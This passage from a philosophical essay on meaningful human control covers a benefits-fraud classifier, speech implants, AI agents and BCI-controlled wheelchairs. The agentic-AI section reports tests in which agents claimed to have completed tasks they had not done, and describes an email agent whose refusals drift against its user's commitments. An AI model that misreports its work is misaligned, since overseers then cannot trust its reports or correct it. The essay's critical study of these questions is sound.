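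Conversely, a system may be under human control even when nobody is operating it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that commanders could keep enough control over an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Commanders would then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they used it elsewhere, responsibility for the result would trace back to that decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control across distance and time, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the people monitoring it were trained, and no procedure guarantees that a busy commander can do this. They also judged in 2018 that robotic weapons could not yet tell civilians from fighters well enough to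 attack unsupervised on an open battlefield.

A system under control in this sense may still do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count both the tracking and tracing conditions as met. This is consistent with their aim of preserving responsibility, but it fits awkwardly with a tracking condition defined in terms of *moral* reasons. Later writers have tried to settle which reasons the condition should cover.

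### Which reasons, and whose

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how close they are to the action. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes their example of a car that steers right. The driver's intention to leave the highway is a near reason. More remote reasons include the plan to get home, the wish to be rested tomorrow and the aim of doing well at work. Other people's reasons, such as the norms behind traffic law, can also be remote reasons.

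Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, recounts a simple rule built on this scale, under which the system should follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more remote one. In one example, a driver called Lucy asks to steer her automated car manually, and it lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish to steer now conflicts with the more remote reason of safety.

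Veluwenkamp objects that intentions, plans and goals are the wrong things to track. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act. If Alida brings an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. An addict constantly acts on strong motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons to stop. Guidance control is meant to explain cases like hers, so Veluwenkamp concludes that tracking must concern normative reasons.

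This creates a new difficulty because, on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a normative reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a design would reduce suffering, that fact is a reason for the operator, the designer and any passer-by. So we cannot tell who controls a system from the fact that it tracks this reason. Veluwenkamp considers rejecting such theories, which would be a significant drawback, or going back to motivating reasons, which would lose the support of the theory of responsibility. He prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only as a standard for how the system should behave.

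Requiring a system to track only good reasons can be too strict, even as a standard for behaviour. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his automated car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. One solution is to limit which reasons a system considers.

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. One property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car is designed to function, and a moral domain adds moral boundaries. As Kozlovski illustrates, it could forbid the car to cross lawns except in an emergency and require it to disregard the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. Another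 property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the system and its context. This property is missing if the car and the driver each rely on the other to watch the road. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each property necessary but accept that a system could have all four and still not be fully under meaningful human control.

### Whose reasons does a fraud score serve?

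The caseworker's classifier shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2 per cent, or 200, are fraudulent. The classifier correctly flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims, or 160, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 honest claims, or 490. So about one in four of the 650 flagged claims is fraudulent.

All 650 claims scored at least 0.70, the office's threshold. If the scores were true probabilities, at least 455 of these claims would be fraudulent. A caseworker who reads a score of 0.83 as an 83 per cent chance of fraud is therefore badly misled. The scores could be this inaccurate if the developers had trained the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims. In such a sample, about 94 per cent of flags would be correct at the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

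Suppose a threshold of 0.85 would catch 60 per cent of the fraud and flag only 1 per cent of honest claims.

| Threshold | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Fraudulent claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 160 | 490 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 120 | 98 | 80 |

By keeping the threshold at 0.70, the managers catch 40 more fraudulent claims and put 392 more honest people under suspicion, or about ten for each extra fraud caught. This choice may serve the agency's reason to protect public money, or only a manager's wish to meet a savings target. Honest claimants and overloaded caseworkers have reasons to want the higher threshold.

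Whether 0.70 is defensible depends on what a flag leads to. If each flag leads to a polite telephone call, 490 false flags do fairly little harm, but if each one stops the rent money, 490 honest households risk falling into arrears. Suppose the managers chose 0.70 when a flag meant a call, and the agency later made suspension automatic without reconsidering the number. The system would then fail at tracking, because the reasons would have changed while its behaviour stayed the same.

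The classifier also fails to track some of the facts. A claimant who missed two deadlines because she was in hospital gets the same score as one who missed them to hide income. A careful fraudster who meets every deadline and never moves house scores only 0.12. The classifier detects disorder in people's lives, much as the wolf classifier detected snow. But the tracking condition applies to the whole system of people and machines, so caseworkers who read each file and find the hospital letter could make up for this. The agency could also change the classifier's surroundings, for example by suspending deadlines for claimants in hospital so that none are recorded as missed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest changing the surroundings of automated cars too, by giving them their own lanes to keep them away from cyclists.

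Tracing may fail even if everyone means well. The developers know the error rates but assume that caseworkers make the moral decision. The caseworkers know that claimants will blame them but trust the scores too much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers and military commanders and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap because no single person meets both requirements.

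The words "in the position to understand" complicate this verdict. A manager who knows that the office is accountable to claimants, and who could have asked for the error rates, arguably meets the tracing condition even if she never asked. That is a good reason to blame her afterwards, but it does not help the 490 honest people before then. The agency could do more to help those people by telling caseworkers that three in four flags are wrong and giving them time to act on this.

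### A speaker's reason for a word

The fraud score affects many people with different reasons, but the reasons that matter for a speech implant belong almost entirely to its user. If he tries to say "pat", the nearest reason for the word to appear on the screen is that he is trying to say it. More remote reasons might be that he wants to explain something to a nurse, or to sound like himself.

Nozick's test is whether a different word would have appeared if the user had tried to say a different one. Suppose the decoder rates "b" and "p" as almost equally likely, and the user attempts "The dog wants a pat." The language model's prior favours "pat", so the right sentence appears. But if he had attempted "The dog wants a bat", the screen might still have shown "pat". The sentence is correct, but the decoder chose "pat" over "bat" because of the statistics of English rather than what the user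 tried to say. The low error rate in the 2024 trial, about one word in forty, does not rule this out, because a prior helps most with ordinary sentences. In a more revealing test, users would attempt sentences to which the language model assigns a low probability.

Refinements designed for cars can mislead when applied to speech decoders. Under the rule that gives priority to remote reasons, a decoder could leave out an insult because the user also hopes to stay on good terms with his brother. A decoder that tracked only normative reasons could leave it out because he had good reason not to say it. Either decoder would be improving his speech without his consent. Veluwenkamp could reply that people's right to choose their own words is itself a weighty normative reason. This seems correct, but it means the decoder should follow the speaker's intention even when it is bad. The choice between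 normative and motivating reasons therefore matters much less in practice for speech than for a car or a weapon.

Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether understanding a decoder well enough means knowing its inner logic or only how it typically behaves. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts both conditions to scientific methods and treats them as matters of degree. In a project on brain images, for example, psychiatrists may choose the features a model uses, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can then explain them in their field's terms. If a neural network constructs its own features, it is much harder to tell how they arose or whether they reflect anything a psychiatrist would recognise.

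The speech decoder from the 2023 trial combines both kinds of step. Engineers chose which measures of brain activity it uses, and phonemes are familiar units, so a researcher can check whether a wrong word came from the phoneme probabilities or from the language model. But the network learned how to map brain activity to phonemes from data, and perhaps nobody can say why it favoured "b" on a particular attempt.

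The tracing condition probably does not require that much. It concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have, and an engineer can know when a decoder tends to fail without being able to explain each failure. An experienced user may know this too. Casey Harrell, who used his implant at home for thousands of hours, also had every reason to know that listeners would take its words as his. Such a user may meet the tracing condition at least as well as the engineers, although each retrained version of a decoder must be traceable too.

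### AI agents and reasons set in advance

Both conditions become harder to meet when a system takes hundreds of small actions instead of producing one score or sentence. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour, so she would gain little by delegating if she had to approve each one. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice and clash with existing appointments. Each refusal has a good near reason, such as a slot that is already taken, but the pattern violates her more remote commitment to supervising students.

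Baum and colleagues propose that she write down such remote reasons in a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. The agenda states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when specific rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns she would reject, and revises the agenda. The agenda gives her control only if the agent tracks it, so that changing the agenda changes what the agent does.

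Baum and colleagues use this arrangement to answer Veluwenkamp's worry about reasons that belong to everyone. Reasons attached to a role belong to a particular person. Confidentiality may ultimately be a reason for everyone, but it enters this agenda because she works for an institution with a confidentiality rule, and she has to make time for these students because she supervises them. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer covers only cases where someone occupies such a role. They leave aside systems in which several people share oversight or several agents interact.

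They also hold that she must answer for any harm within the scope of her role, even if she wrote a good agenda and inspected the results carefully. Answering for a harm means explaining and justifying what happened, and she may turn out not to deserve blame. Critics say that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. Their position ensures that someone owes the neglected student an explanation. But it makes her answerable for outcomes she could not have prevented, so being answerable does not by itself show that she had control over them.

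The inspections are a weak point of the proposal. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas and regular reviews could create an illusion of control if they become a ritual. They also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they had not. An overseer who relies on an agent's own reports could therefore approve work that the agent never did. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if they cannot make it meet the proposal's requirements.

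### When reasons do not settle the choice

Tracking is straightforward if the relevant reasons favour one option, but Kozlovski argues that often they do not. One example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. More data or computing power cannot remove it, because no fact is missing.

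The choice of threshold in the benefits office may be such a case. Reasonable managers could disagree about whether catching 40 more fraudulent claims justifies 392 more false flags. An engineer could calculate the best threshold by assuming that detecting one fraud matters as much as avoiding ten false flags, but the calculation would only apply the value judgement the engineer made in choosing the number ten.

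According to Kozlovski, the refinements of tracking leave this problem unsolved. Even normative reasons can fail to settle a choice, and moral boundaries rule out some options without choosing among the rest. Kozlovski also objects that a scale of near and remote reasons needs a common unit of measurement, which may not exist. This objection seems partly mistaken, because the scale orders reasons by how closely they influence the action, not by how much they matter, and such an order does not need a unit of value. But the scale cannot settle a conflict between two equally remote reasons, such as protecting public money and sparing honest claimants.

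Tracing is also harder if it requires someone to explain the system's choices. Kozlovski imagines a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B and cites A's age. The doctor can show that A was an acceptable choice, but cannot explain why B was not chosen, since there were also good reasons to choose B. A caseworker who follows software's advice on which of two flagged claimants to visit first would face the same difficulty.

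Defenders of the account can reply that tracking need not identify a single best option. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allow people to disagree about which norms a system should follow. A system could satisfy the condition by responding correctly whenever reasons settle a matter and otherwise staying within the acceptable options. People can then choose among these options, and the system can track their choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, holds that people can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Baum and colleagues similarly expect reasonable people to write different agendas, and they expect inspections to reveal choices that an agenda left open. In the benefits office, the managers could publish the threshold, their reasons for it and the burden it places on honest claimants, who could then dispute the threshold.

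This reply works well for a choice that people can make once for many cases, such as a threshold. It works less well for individual decisions, because someone has to notice when the reasons don't settle the matter. The classifier's flag looks the same whether the case for investigating is overwhelming or merely acceptable. Designers could have a system decline to advise in doubtful cases, but Kozlovski points out that this might make it nearly useless if such cases are common.

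### A designer who understands and an operator who cannot act

One person anywhere in the chain can meet the tracing condition. Suppose an engineer knows the classifier's error rates and accepts that claimants may hold her to account, while the caseworker has two minutes for each flag and a manager who questions every dismissal. The engineer satisfies the condition even though the caseworker is almost powerless.

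Defenders can answer that this result protects the caseworker. After the fatal crash of the Uber test car in Tempe, the law held only the operator liable. An account that covers the whole chain would also include the people who designed the car and the operator's job. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises Kwik's weapons framework because it concentrates on the operator and leaves out others who influence the system. Calvert also describes a model for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. A similar model could give the caseworker a low score and the managers a high one.

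Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that users should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make that check feasible. A pilot who could have checked a collision-avoidance system but did not may be responsible if the system later leaves no way to avoid a crash. If the pilot could not have discovered the problem, responsibility may trace back to inspectors or designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing is supposed to prevent harm as well as allocate blame, so it needs people who are able and motivated to act. Kozlovski reads the tracing condition the same way, and says that a company does not satisfy it by arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible.

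These replies make the account more plausible, but they add to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's formal condition, which requires understanding but not power. The engineer who understands the classifier may have no authority over how the benefits office uses it. A caseworker needs something closer to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, which here means the authority and time to dismiss a flag.

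Speech implants show a further weakness. Suppose the engineers understand a decoder thoroughly and accept responsibility for it, but the user cannot correct a sentence before a synthetic voice reads it aloud. The tracing condition is satisfied, yet listeners will attribute to him words he never tried to say. With a speech implant, the people who understand the system and can act on that understanding must include the speaker.

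## The view that a decoder is a tool its user answers for

A speaker who knows how a decoder tends to fail, and can act on that knowledge, is in much the same position as anyone who uses an imperfect tool, such as a car with worn brakes or a phone that changes the words they type. When something goes wrong, others ask what the person was trying to do, what they knew about the tool and what risk they took. They seldom need to know exactly which part failed. On the tool view, the same questions settle who is to blame when a person acts through a BCI, without a new theory of responsibility.

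### Blame without checking the decoder

In *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2024) proposes that, at least when we assess moral culpability, we should treat action through a BCI like action through an ordinary, if complex, tool. He rejects as confused the natural assumption that we must know whether the device decoded the user's intention correctly before we can tell whether the user is culpable for what it did.

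Correct decoding is neither necessary nor sufficient for blame. Suppose a man steers his wheelchair with a BCI and tries to ram a neighbour he hates, but the decoder misreads the command and turns the chair away. He is still to blame for trying. He is also to blame if he ignores a warning that the decoder needs recalibrating, and a decoding error then makes the chair swerve into a passer-by. But if the decoder works perfectly and the chair, going exactly where he intends, hits a child who has run out from behind a pillar, he has done nothing wrong.

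The decoder's accuracy can still matter as evidence. If the chair hits the hated neighbour, an investigator has to find out whether the man meant it to. After a car crash, the investigator could ask the driver, but this man may be able to answer only through another decoder. So even if blame depends on what he intended, and not on whether the device matched it, a court might need to know how reliable the device was to determine what he intended.

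### Is the output something the user did?

The comparison with tools assumes that the user acted. A carpenter uses a hammer by moving an arm, but a BCI user may not move. As Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) put it in *Doing Things with Thoughts*, "A motionless body, the epitome of inaction, might be acting." They classify what a BCI user does as a *non-basic* action, an action someone performs by doing something else. Raising a hand is a basic action because a person does it directly, while greeting a friend by raising a hand is non-basic. Similarly, a BCI user moves a cursor by imagining a movement, with the mental act replacing the hand movement and the device serving as the tool.

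Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, in *When Thinking Is Doing* (2020), also think BCI-mediated action is mostly like conventional action. They want lawmakers to broaden the current definition of an action, a "willed bodily movement", to cover these cases. But they hold that control differs, in that people have limited control over a BCI through their brain states and cannot always foresee what the device will do.

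A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog gives a deliberately extreme example. A man sends a brain-controlled robot out to buy groceries, fails to control it well enough, and it mows down 40 people at the deli counter. He did not intend to hurt them and did not physically do it, so he seems to lack both the guilty mind and the guilty act that criminal law normally requires. The tool view can address the guilty mind fairly simply, because carelessness doesn't require an intention to harm. He is to blame if he sent out a machine he should have known he could not control. The broader definition of action would address the guilty act.

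Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, doubts that all BCI outputs are intentional actions. Mehta objects that Steinert and colleagues explain when a user *experiences* an output as an action, not when it is one. Mehta's alternative draws partly on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who sets two conditions for an intentional action. The intention must accurately represent the movement, and the person must guide the movement as it unfolds.

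Mehta's example is Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's brain implant, who plays chess on a computer by imagining the cursor moving. Suppose he pictures moving a pawn to d3 and to d4, and ends up intending d3. If the decoder responds to the picture of d4, the wrong move appears on the screen. Mehta calls this output voluntary, because Arbaugh wanted to play and willingly imagined the moves, but unintentional, because he had only been considering d4. The decoder may be unable to distinguish considering a move from intending it, a problem Mehta calls the *contemplation conundrum*.

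According to Mehta, no known signal separates imagining an act from intending it. A decoder could respond only to the strongest signal, on the assumption that people imagine the move they intend more vividly, though Mehta replies that vividness varies greatly from person to person. Users could learn to keep idle thoughts below the decoder's threshold, but the training is long and tiring.

The chess example probably exaggerates the danger. Arbaugh imagines the cursor moving, and to play d4 he has to reach the pawn, select it and put it down on the right square, which one stray image would rarely do. The worry is more serious for a device that acts on a single command, such as "turn left". Mehta also treats attempting a movement and imagining it as the same thing. Experiments that compare their signals bear on whether a decoder could tell them apart.

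A defender of the tool view can accept that some outputs are voluntary but unintentional. Slips of the hand are too, and we judge them by asking whether the person should have guarded against them. But a BCI is an unusual tool because merely thinking about an action might trigger it, whereas imagining a cut does not move a saw.

### Miller's two problems of moral luck

This difference could make it unfair to judge BCI users as we judge other people. Philosophers speak of *moral luck* when someone's blameworthiness depends partly on things beyond their control. In the usual example, two equally reckless drivers swerve onto different pavements, and only one of them kills pedestrians, because the other pavement is empty. Many people feel that the driver who kills deserves more blame. Others think this is unfair, because two people cannot differ in blameworthiness if they differ only in things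 beyond their control.

Miller's *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* starts with an easy case. At a dull faculty meeting, Paul finds himself vividly imagining throwing a glass of water in a colleague's face. His BCI misreads this as a command, and his prosthetic arm throws the water. Paul did not choose to imagine it, so he is not to blame for the image or for what it caused.

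In the harder case, the mental act is voluntary and wrong. Terry stands on top of a skyscraper with Gary, a business rival, and plans to push him off at some later date. His conscience troubles him moments later, and he gives up the plan. Barry forms the same plan and would also have given it up. But Barry has prosthetic arms controlled by a BCI, which mistakes his plan for an intention to push now, and the arms push Gary to his death. Barry had learned in training that the device can make this mistake, though he wasn't thinking of it at the time.

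The first problem is that Barry seems more blameworthy than Terry, although their cases differ only in the device's error. The second concerns punishment, and Miller illustrates it by comparing Barry with Jerry, whose car occasionally veers to the right. Jerry can't afford to repair it, has no public transport and can't find a job nearer home. One evening the car veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter, since he should have been aware of the risk even if it was not on his mind. If so, it seems that Barry deserves punishment for Gary's death, while Terry deserves none.

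One possible response is that Barry did have more control than he seems to. He knew about the fault, so he could have avoided forming plans that would be dangerous if the device acted on them early. Miller rejects this because an outcome can be foreseeable without being *reasonably* foreseeable. To foresee such accidents, Barry would have to check every passing plan in case his device misread it, and so live in "perpetual slow motion". Miller's argument then runs as follows:

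1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if it was reasonable to expect them to avoid it.
2. It was reasonable to expect this only if it was reasonable to expect them to realise that the outcome might follow.
3. It was not reasonable to expect Barry to realise this about Gary's death.
4. So it is not fair to blame him for the death, and without blame he does not deserve punishment for it either.

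Barry remains blameworthy for forming the plan, just as Terry is. Miller's earlier commentary, *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*, raised the problem without choosing a solution.

The third step is the weakest, because although perhaps nobody can monitor every plan, it might be reasonable to expect Barry to watch for murderous ones. Miller answers that many other plans are dangerous too. For example, Carrie plans to submit a fraudulent tax return after answering a text message, and her prosthetic hand submits it at once. Sherry plans to test her new car's acceleration after lunch, and her prosthetic leg presses the pedal immediately. If users had to watch for all such plans, the burden would again be too great.

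But a duty to watch for plans to kill does not have to lead to a duty to watch for plans to cheat on taxes. People already take more care when more is at stake. Besides, Barry was already obliged not to plan a murder, so asking him to be careful about this does not interfere with anything he was entitled to do. Miller acknowledges in a note that someone could hold users responsible for a very restricted set of violent plans and excuse them for all others. This mixed view seems more plausible than excusing Barry completely.

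Miller's evidence about the burden is also indirect. He cites focus groups on a BCI for spelling, in which four of eight groups worried about mental fatigue and five of eight found it hard to concentrate when, for example, a phone rang or a dog barked. This suggests that using a BCI can be tiring, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to notice a plan to kill somebody.

Even if Barry is not to blame for Gary's death, he should not dismiss it. Miller suggests that Barry might feel *agent-regret*, Bernard Williams's term for what a lorry driver feels after killing a child through no fault of his own. A bystander can regret the death too, but the driver also regrets that he was the one driving. Gary's family might refuse to be in the same room as Barry even if they don't claim he was at fault.

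Because of agent-regret, how responsible users feel is an unreliable guide to how much responsibility they deserve. Nierula and colleagues found that felt responsibility correlated with activity in the brain's sensorimotor areas, but this finding is only about the feeling. LMU Munich's *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI)* lists a German survey about BCIs and a study of the ethics from the users' perspective. Surveys can show whom people would hold responsible. If most people blamed Barry, Miller's argument would conflict with common opinion, but a defender could reply that people often blame the unlucky driver too.

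### A wheelchair in a crowd

Most accidents with BCIs will involve users who intend no harm. Suppose a paralysed man uses a BCI to steer his wheelchair across a crowded station. He learned in training that the BCI misreads one command in fifty. The crossing takes 100 commands. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent.

Most errors will only make the chair wobble. Suppose that at full speed in this crowd, one error in twenty makes the chair hit someone. Each command then has a 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 chance of causing a collision, and the chance of at least one collision during the whole crossing is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other invented figures.

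| Situation | Commands misread | Errors that hit someone | Chance of a collision in 100 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, full speed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 9.5% |
| Crowd, low speed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 1.0% |
| Quiet street | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Crowd, full speed, better decoder | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.1% |

If the man has the error rate in mind and crosses at full speed to save a minute, he is reckless, and he is to blame if he hits someone, even though the decoder misread him. If he knows the rate but is thinking about his train, he is careless instead of reckless. Miller's excuse for Barry does little to excuse the man, because Barry would have had to check countless plans, while driving through a crowd is a single, recognisable situation. Miller also says that Jerry could reasonably be expected to remember the danger of driving his car.

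His *knowledge* changes the verdict most when someone has misled him. Suppose the manufacturer told him the device misreads one command in 5,000, when it actually misreads one in fifty. The real risk is still 9.5 per cent, but the risk he could reasonably foresee is 0.1 per cent. He is probably blameless, and the manufacturer is to blame if it knew or should have known the true figure. Even an accurate average can mislead him. If the manufacturer measured one error in fifty in a quiet room, the error rate may be higher in a station, where there is far more to distract him.

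The *stakes* include both the harm he might do to others and what he would lose by waiting. A low-speed collision in the ticket hall may bruise someone's shin, but the same error near the edge of a platform could kill. A 1 per cent chance of error that seems tolerable in the hall is therefore much too high near the edge. He can justify more risk to reach a hospital than to reach a coffee shop, but even a hospital appointment would not justify full speed along the platform.

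The *alternatives* matter because they determine what more he could have done. If a quiet corridor leads to the same train and adds five minutes, crossing the crowd at full speed is hard to defend. If there is no other route, he can still slow down, ask a companion to walk ahead or let the crowd thin out. Once he has done what he can, a remaining 1 per cent risk of a bruise seems acceptable, and if he does hit someone, agent-regret is more fitting than guilt. Jerry had no alternatives either, yet Miller thinks he plausibly deserves punishment. The two verdicts are compatible only because a car that veers can easily kill. Having no alternative can justify a risk of minor harm, but it does less to justify a risk of death.

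### Users who did not choose the risk

We blame people for using faulty tools partly because they could have chosen better ones. In the introduction to *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich), which contains Rathkopf's chapter, Heinrichs points out that the word "tools" suggests an autonomous person who rationally chooses instruments for purposes they already have. Many things people think and act with do not fit this picture. Someone who can move or speak only through a BCI may have agreed to the surgery, but they did not choose the error rate and had no comparable device to turn to. Some manufacturers of neural implants have stopped supporting their devices, so the user may also lose whatever control over the risk they had at first. A user whose decoder nobody will recalibrate is rather like Jerry, who cannot pay for the repair.

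Miller reports that Rainey and colleagues would treat an able-bodied person who flies a drone by BCI for fun differently from a disabled person who uses a BCI all day. We can ask the hobbyist to be extraordinarily careful for an hour, or to stop, but it would be unfair to expect the disabled user to be that careful all the time.

This objection reduces how much care others can fairly demand, but it does not show that the user is not responsible. A woman who needs glasses did not choose her eyesight, but she still may not drive when they are broken. Giving up driving for a week, however, would be a much smaller burden for her than avoiding every station, market and school gate would be for the man in the wheelchair. A rule that kept him out of crowds would place almost the whole burden of other people's safety on him. It would be fairer to require slower speeds in crowds and to make the manufacturer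 keep the decoder accurate.

A person the chair knocks down may also want compensation, which is separate from blame. Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2018) approached the liability of BCI users from legal principles. INTERFACES, an international research project, summarises their question as whether the person, the machine, both or neither is responsible when a BCI harms someone. A legal system can order compensation without finding anyone at fault, for example through compulsory insurance. The injured person can then have her hospital bill paid without anyone exaggerating the user's guilt. The argument from dependence then concerns who should pay for the insurance, and there is a good case for sharing the cost among manufacturers, health services and the public instead of charging it all to the user.

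### Users who cannot know the risk

The verdicts on the wheelchair also assume that the man could know the error rate. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, explain why a decoder's user may lack this knowledge. The decoder's workings can be *inscrutable*, so that neither the user nor perhaps an expert understands why it produced a particular command. Its evidence is also *inconclusive*, because it is always somewhat uncertain which brain state the signal represents. The chair may therefore move in a way that surprises the person steering it.

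Wolkenstein and colleagues think this is less serious for decoders than for other algorithms. A decoder uses a fairly narrow set of data, so there are fewer possible results to understand, and the user is usually the one who experiences them. A bank, by contrast, uses a credit-rating algorithm to make decisions about somebody else, who can complain and ask for an explanation. They add that the situation is different when a decoder's results affect someone other than the user, as when a BCI-controlled wheelchair hits a bystander.

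A defender of the tool view can add that drivers know how their brakes behave, though few could explain how brakes work. Likewise, the man in the wheelchair needs to know only how often the decoder errs, in which situations, and what warning he will get, if any. Independent testing, one of the remedies that Wolkenstein and colleagues discuss, could provide this information. The decoder could also be designed to wait longer before acting, which usually makes its classifications more accurate but would make the chair respond more slowly.

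This reply fails if the decoder's behaviour is not stable. Brakes wear out gradually and often squeal first, but a decoder can become less accurate from one day to the next, or make different errors after retraining. If nobody tells the user about the change, his past experience is a poor guide to how the decoder will behave. He then lacks the knowledge that makes it fair to blame people for how they use tools, and the blame should fall on those who could have tested the decoder and warned him.

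The benefits caseworker's position is more like the bank's than the wheelchair user's, because the claimant, not the caseworker, bears the classifier's errors. A caseworker who knows that three in four flags are wrong and suspends payments without reading the files is using a bad tool recklessly. If the managers hide the error rate, they deserve most of the blame. But the caseworker also did not choose the software and may not be allowed to work without it, so a defender of the tool view cannot simply hold whoever clicks "confirm" responsible.

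All these cases treat the device as something that carries out a command well or badly, but some BCIs do more. Wolkenstein and colleagues mention a wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself, and proposals for automatic completion and correction. Where language models help form speech output, Maslen and Rainey (2020) ask about ownership of the words as well as control, in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*. Unlike an ordinary tool such as a saw, some of these systems can complete an action based on an estimate of what the user probably wanted.

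## The view that control is shared between person and model

When a system completes a person's action by estimating what they wanted, the result comes from both the person and the system. A word on an implant user's screen, for example, depends partly on the user's attempt to say it and partly on a language model's predictions of likely English. The shared-control view counts the model as a second contributor, whose estimate can differ from what the person is trying to do, while the tool view counts it as part of the equipment. On the shared-control view, whether the person is in control depends on how the system combines the two contributions and whether the person still determines the part of the result that matters.

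Engineers have long used shared control to keep wheelchairs and robots from hitting things. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes levels of shared control ranging from devices whose sensors only pass information to the user to devices that are semi-autonomous. The user's decoded signal has less effect on what the device does as the sensors' influence increases.

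### How a blend can reverse a command

One simple way to combine the two contributions is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) · u_person + a · u_model

Here u_person is the command decoded from the person, u_model is the model's command, and a is the model's weight, which ranges from 0, where the person has sole control, to 1, where the model does.

Suppose that −1 sends a wheelchair left at full speed and +1 sends it right at full speed. The user commands left. The model, which expects him to go to a door on the right, commands right. If a = 0.6, the result is

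u = 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) = +0.2

and the chair moves slowly to the right. The user had 40 per cent of the weight but no say over the direction. When the two commands are opposite and equally strong, the user settles the direction if a is below 0.5, and the model settles it if a is above 0.5. Trying harder would not help him here, because he would need a command stronger than −1.5 to turn the chair left, and the scale stops at −1.

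Whether this is a loss depends on why the commands differ. If there is a staircase on the left that the user has not seen, the chair has done what he would want. If he has seen a friend on the left, the chair has taken him away from her. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the value of a does not indicate whether the system acts in line with his reasons.

Designers can vary the weight *a*. In many assistive robots, control switches back and forth between user and machine. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, note that earlier user studies linked this switching to frustration and a weaker sense of agency, and they propose a continuous blend instead. A designer could also raise the model's weight only when the model is confident, but that works only if confident estimates are usually right. *Prototyping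 Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* examined systems that combine a neural decoder with a language model and found that their confidence did not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. A weight based on such confidence would sometimes give the model most control when it was wrong.

### Goals for movement, process for speech

Maslen and Rainey argue that the part of control worth keeping differs between movement and speech. They first distinguish two kinds of accuracy in speech devices. A device has *technical accuracy* if each stage faithfully represents the one before it, from the recorded brain activity to the synthetic voice. It has *semantic accuracy* if the output matches what the user wanted to say. Technical accuracy does not guarantee semantic accuracy, because a language model adds information when the user's signal is weak or ambiguous.

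Semantic accuracy is also hard to check, because there is often no finished sentence to compare the output with. People may start to speak with what Maslen and Rainey call *hazy intentions*. They know only that they want to agree or to dispute a point, and they find the words as they go, sometimes surprising themselves with a word they have never used before. If a language model chooses the words for them, they may be unable to tell whether the sentence is the one they were about to form.

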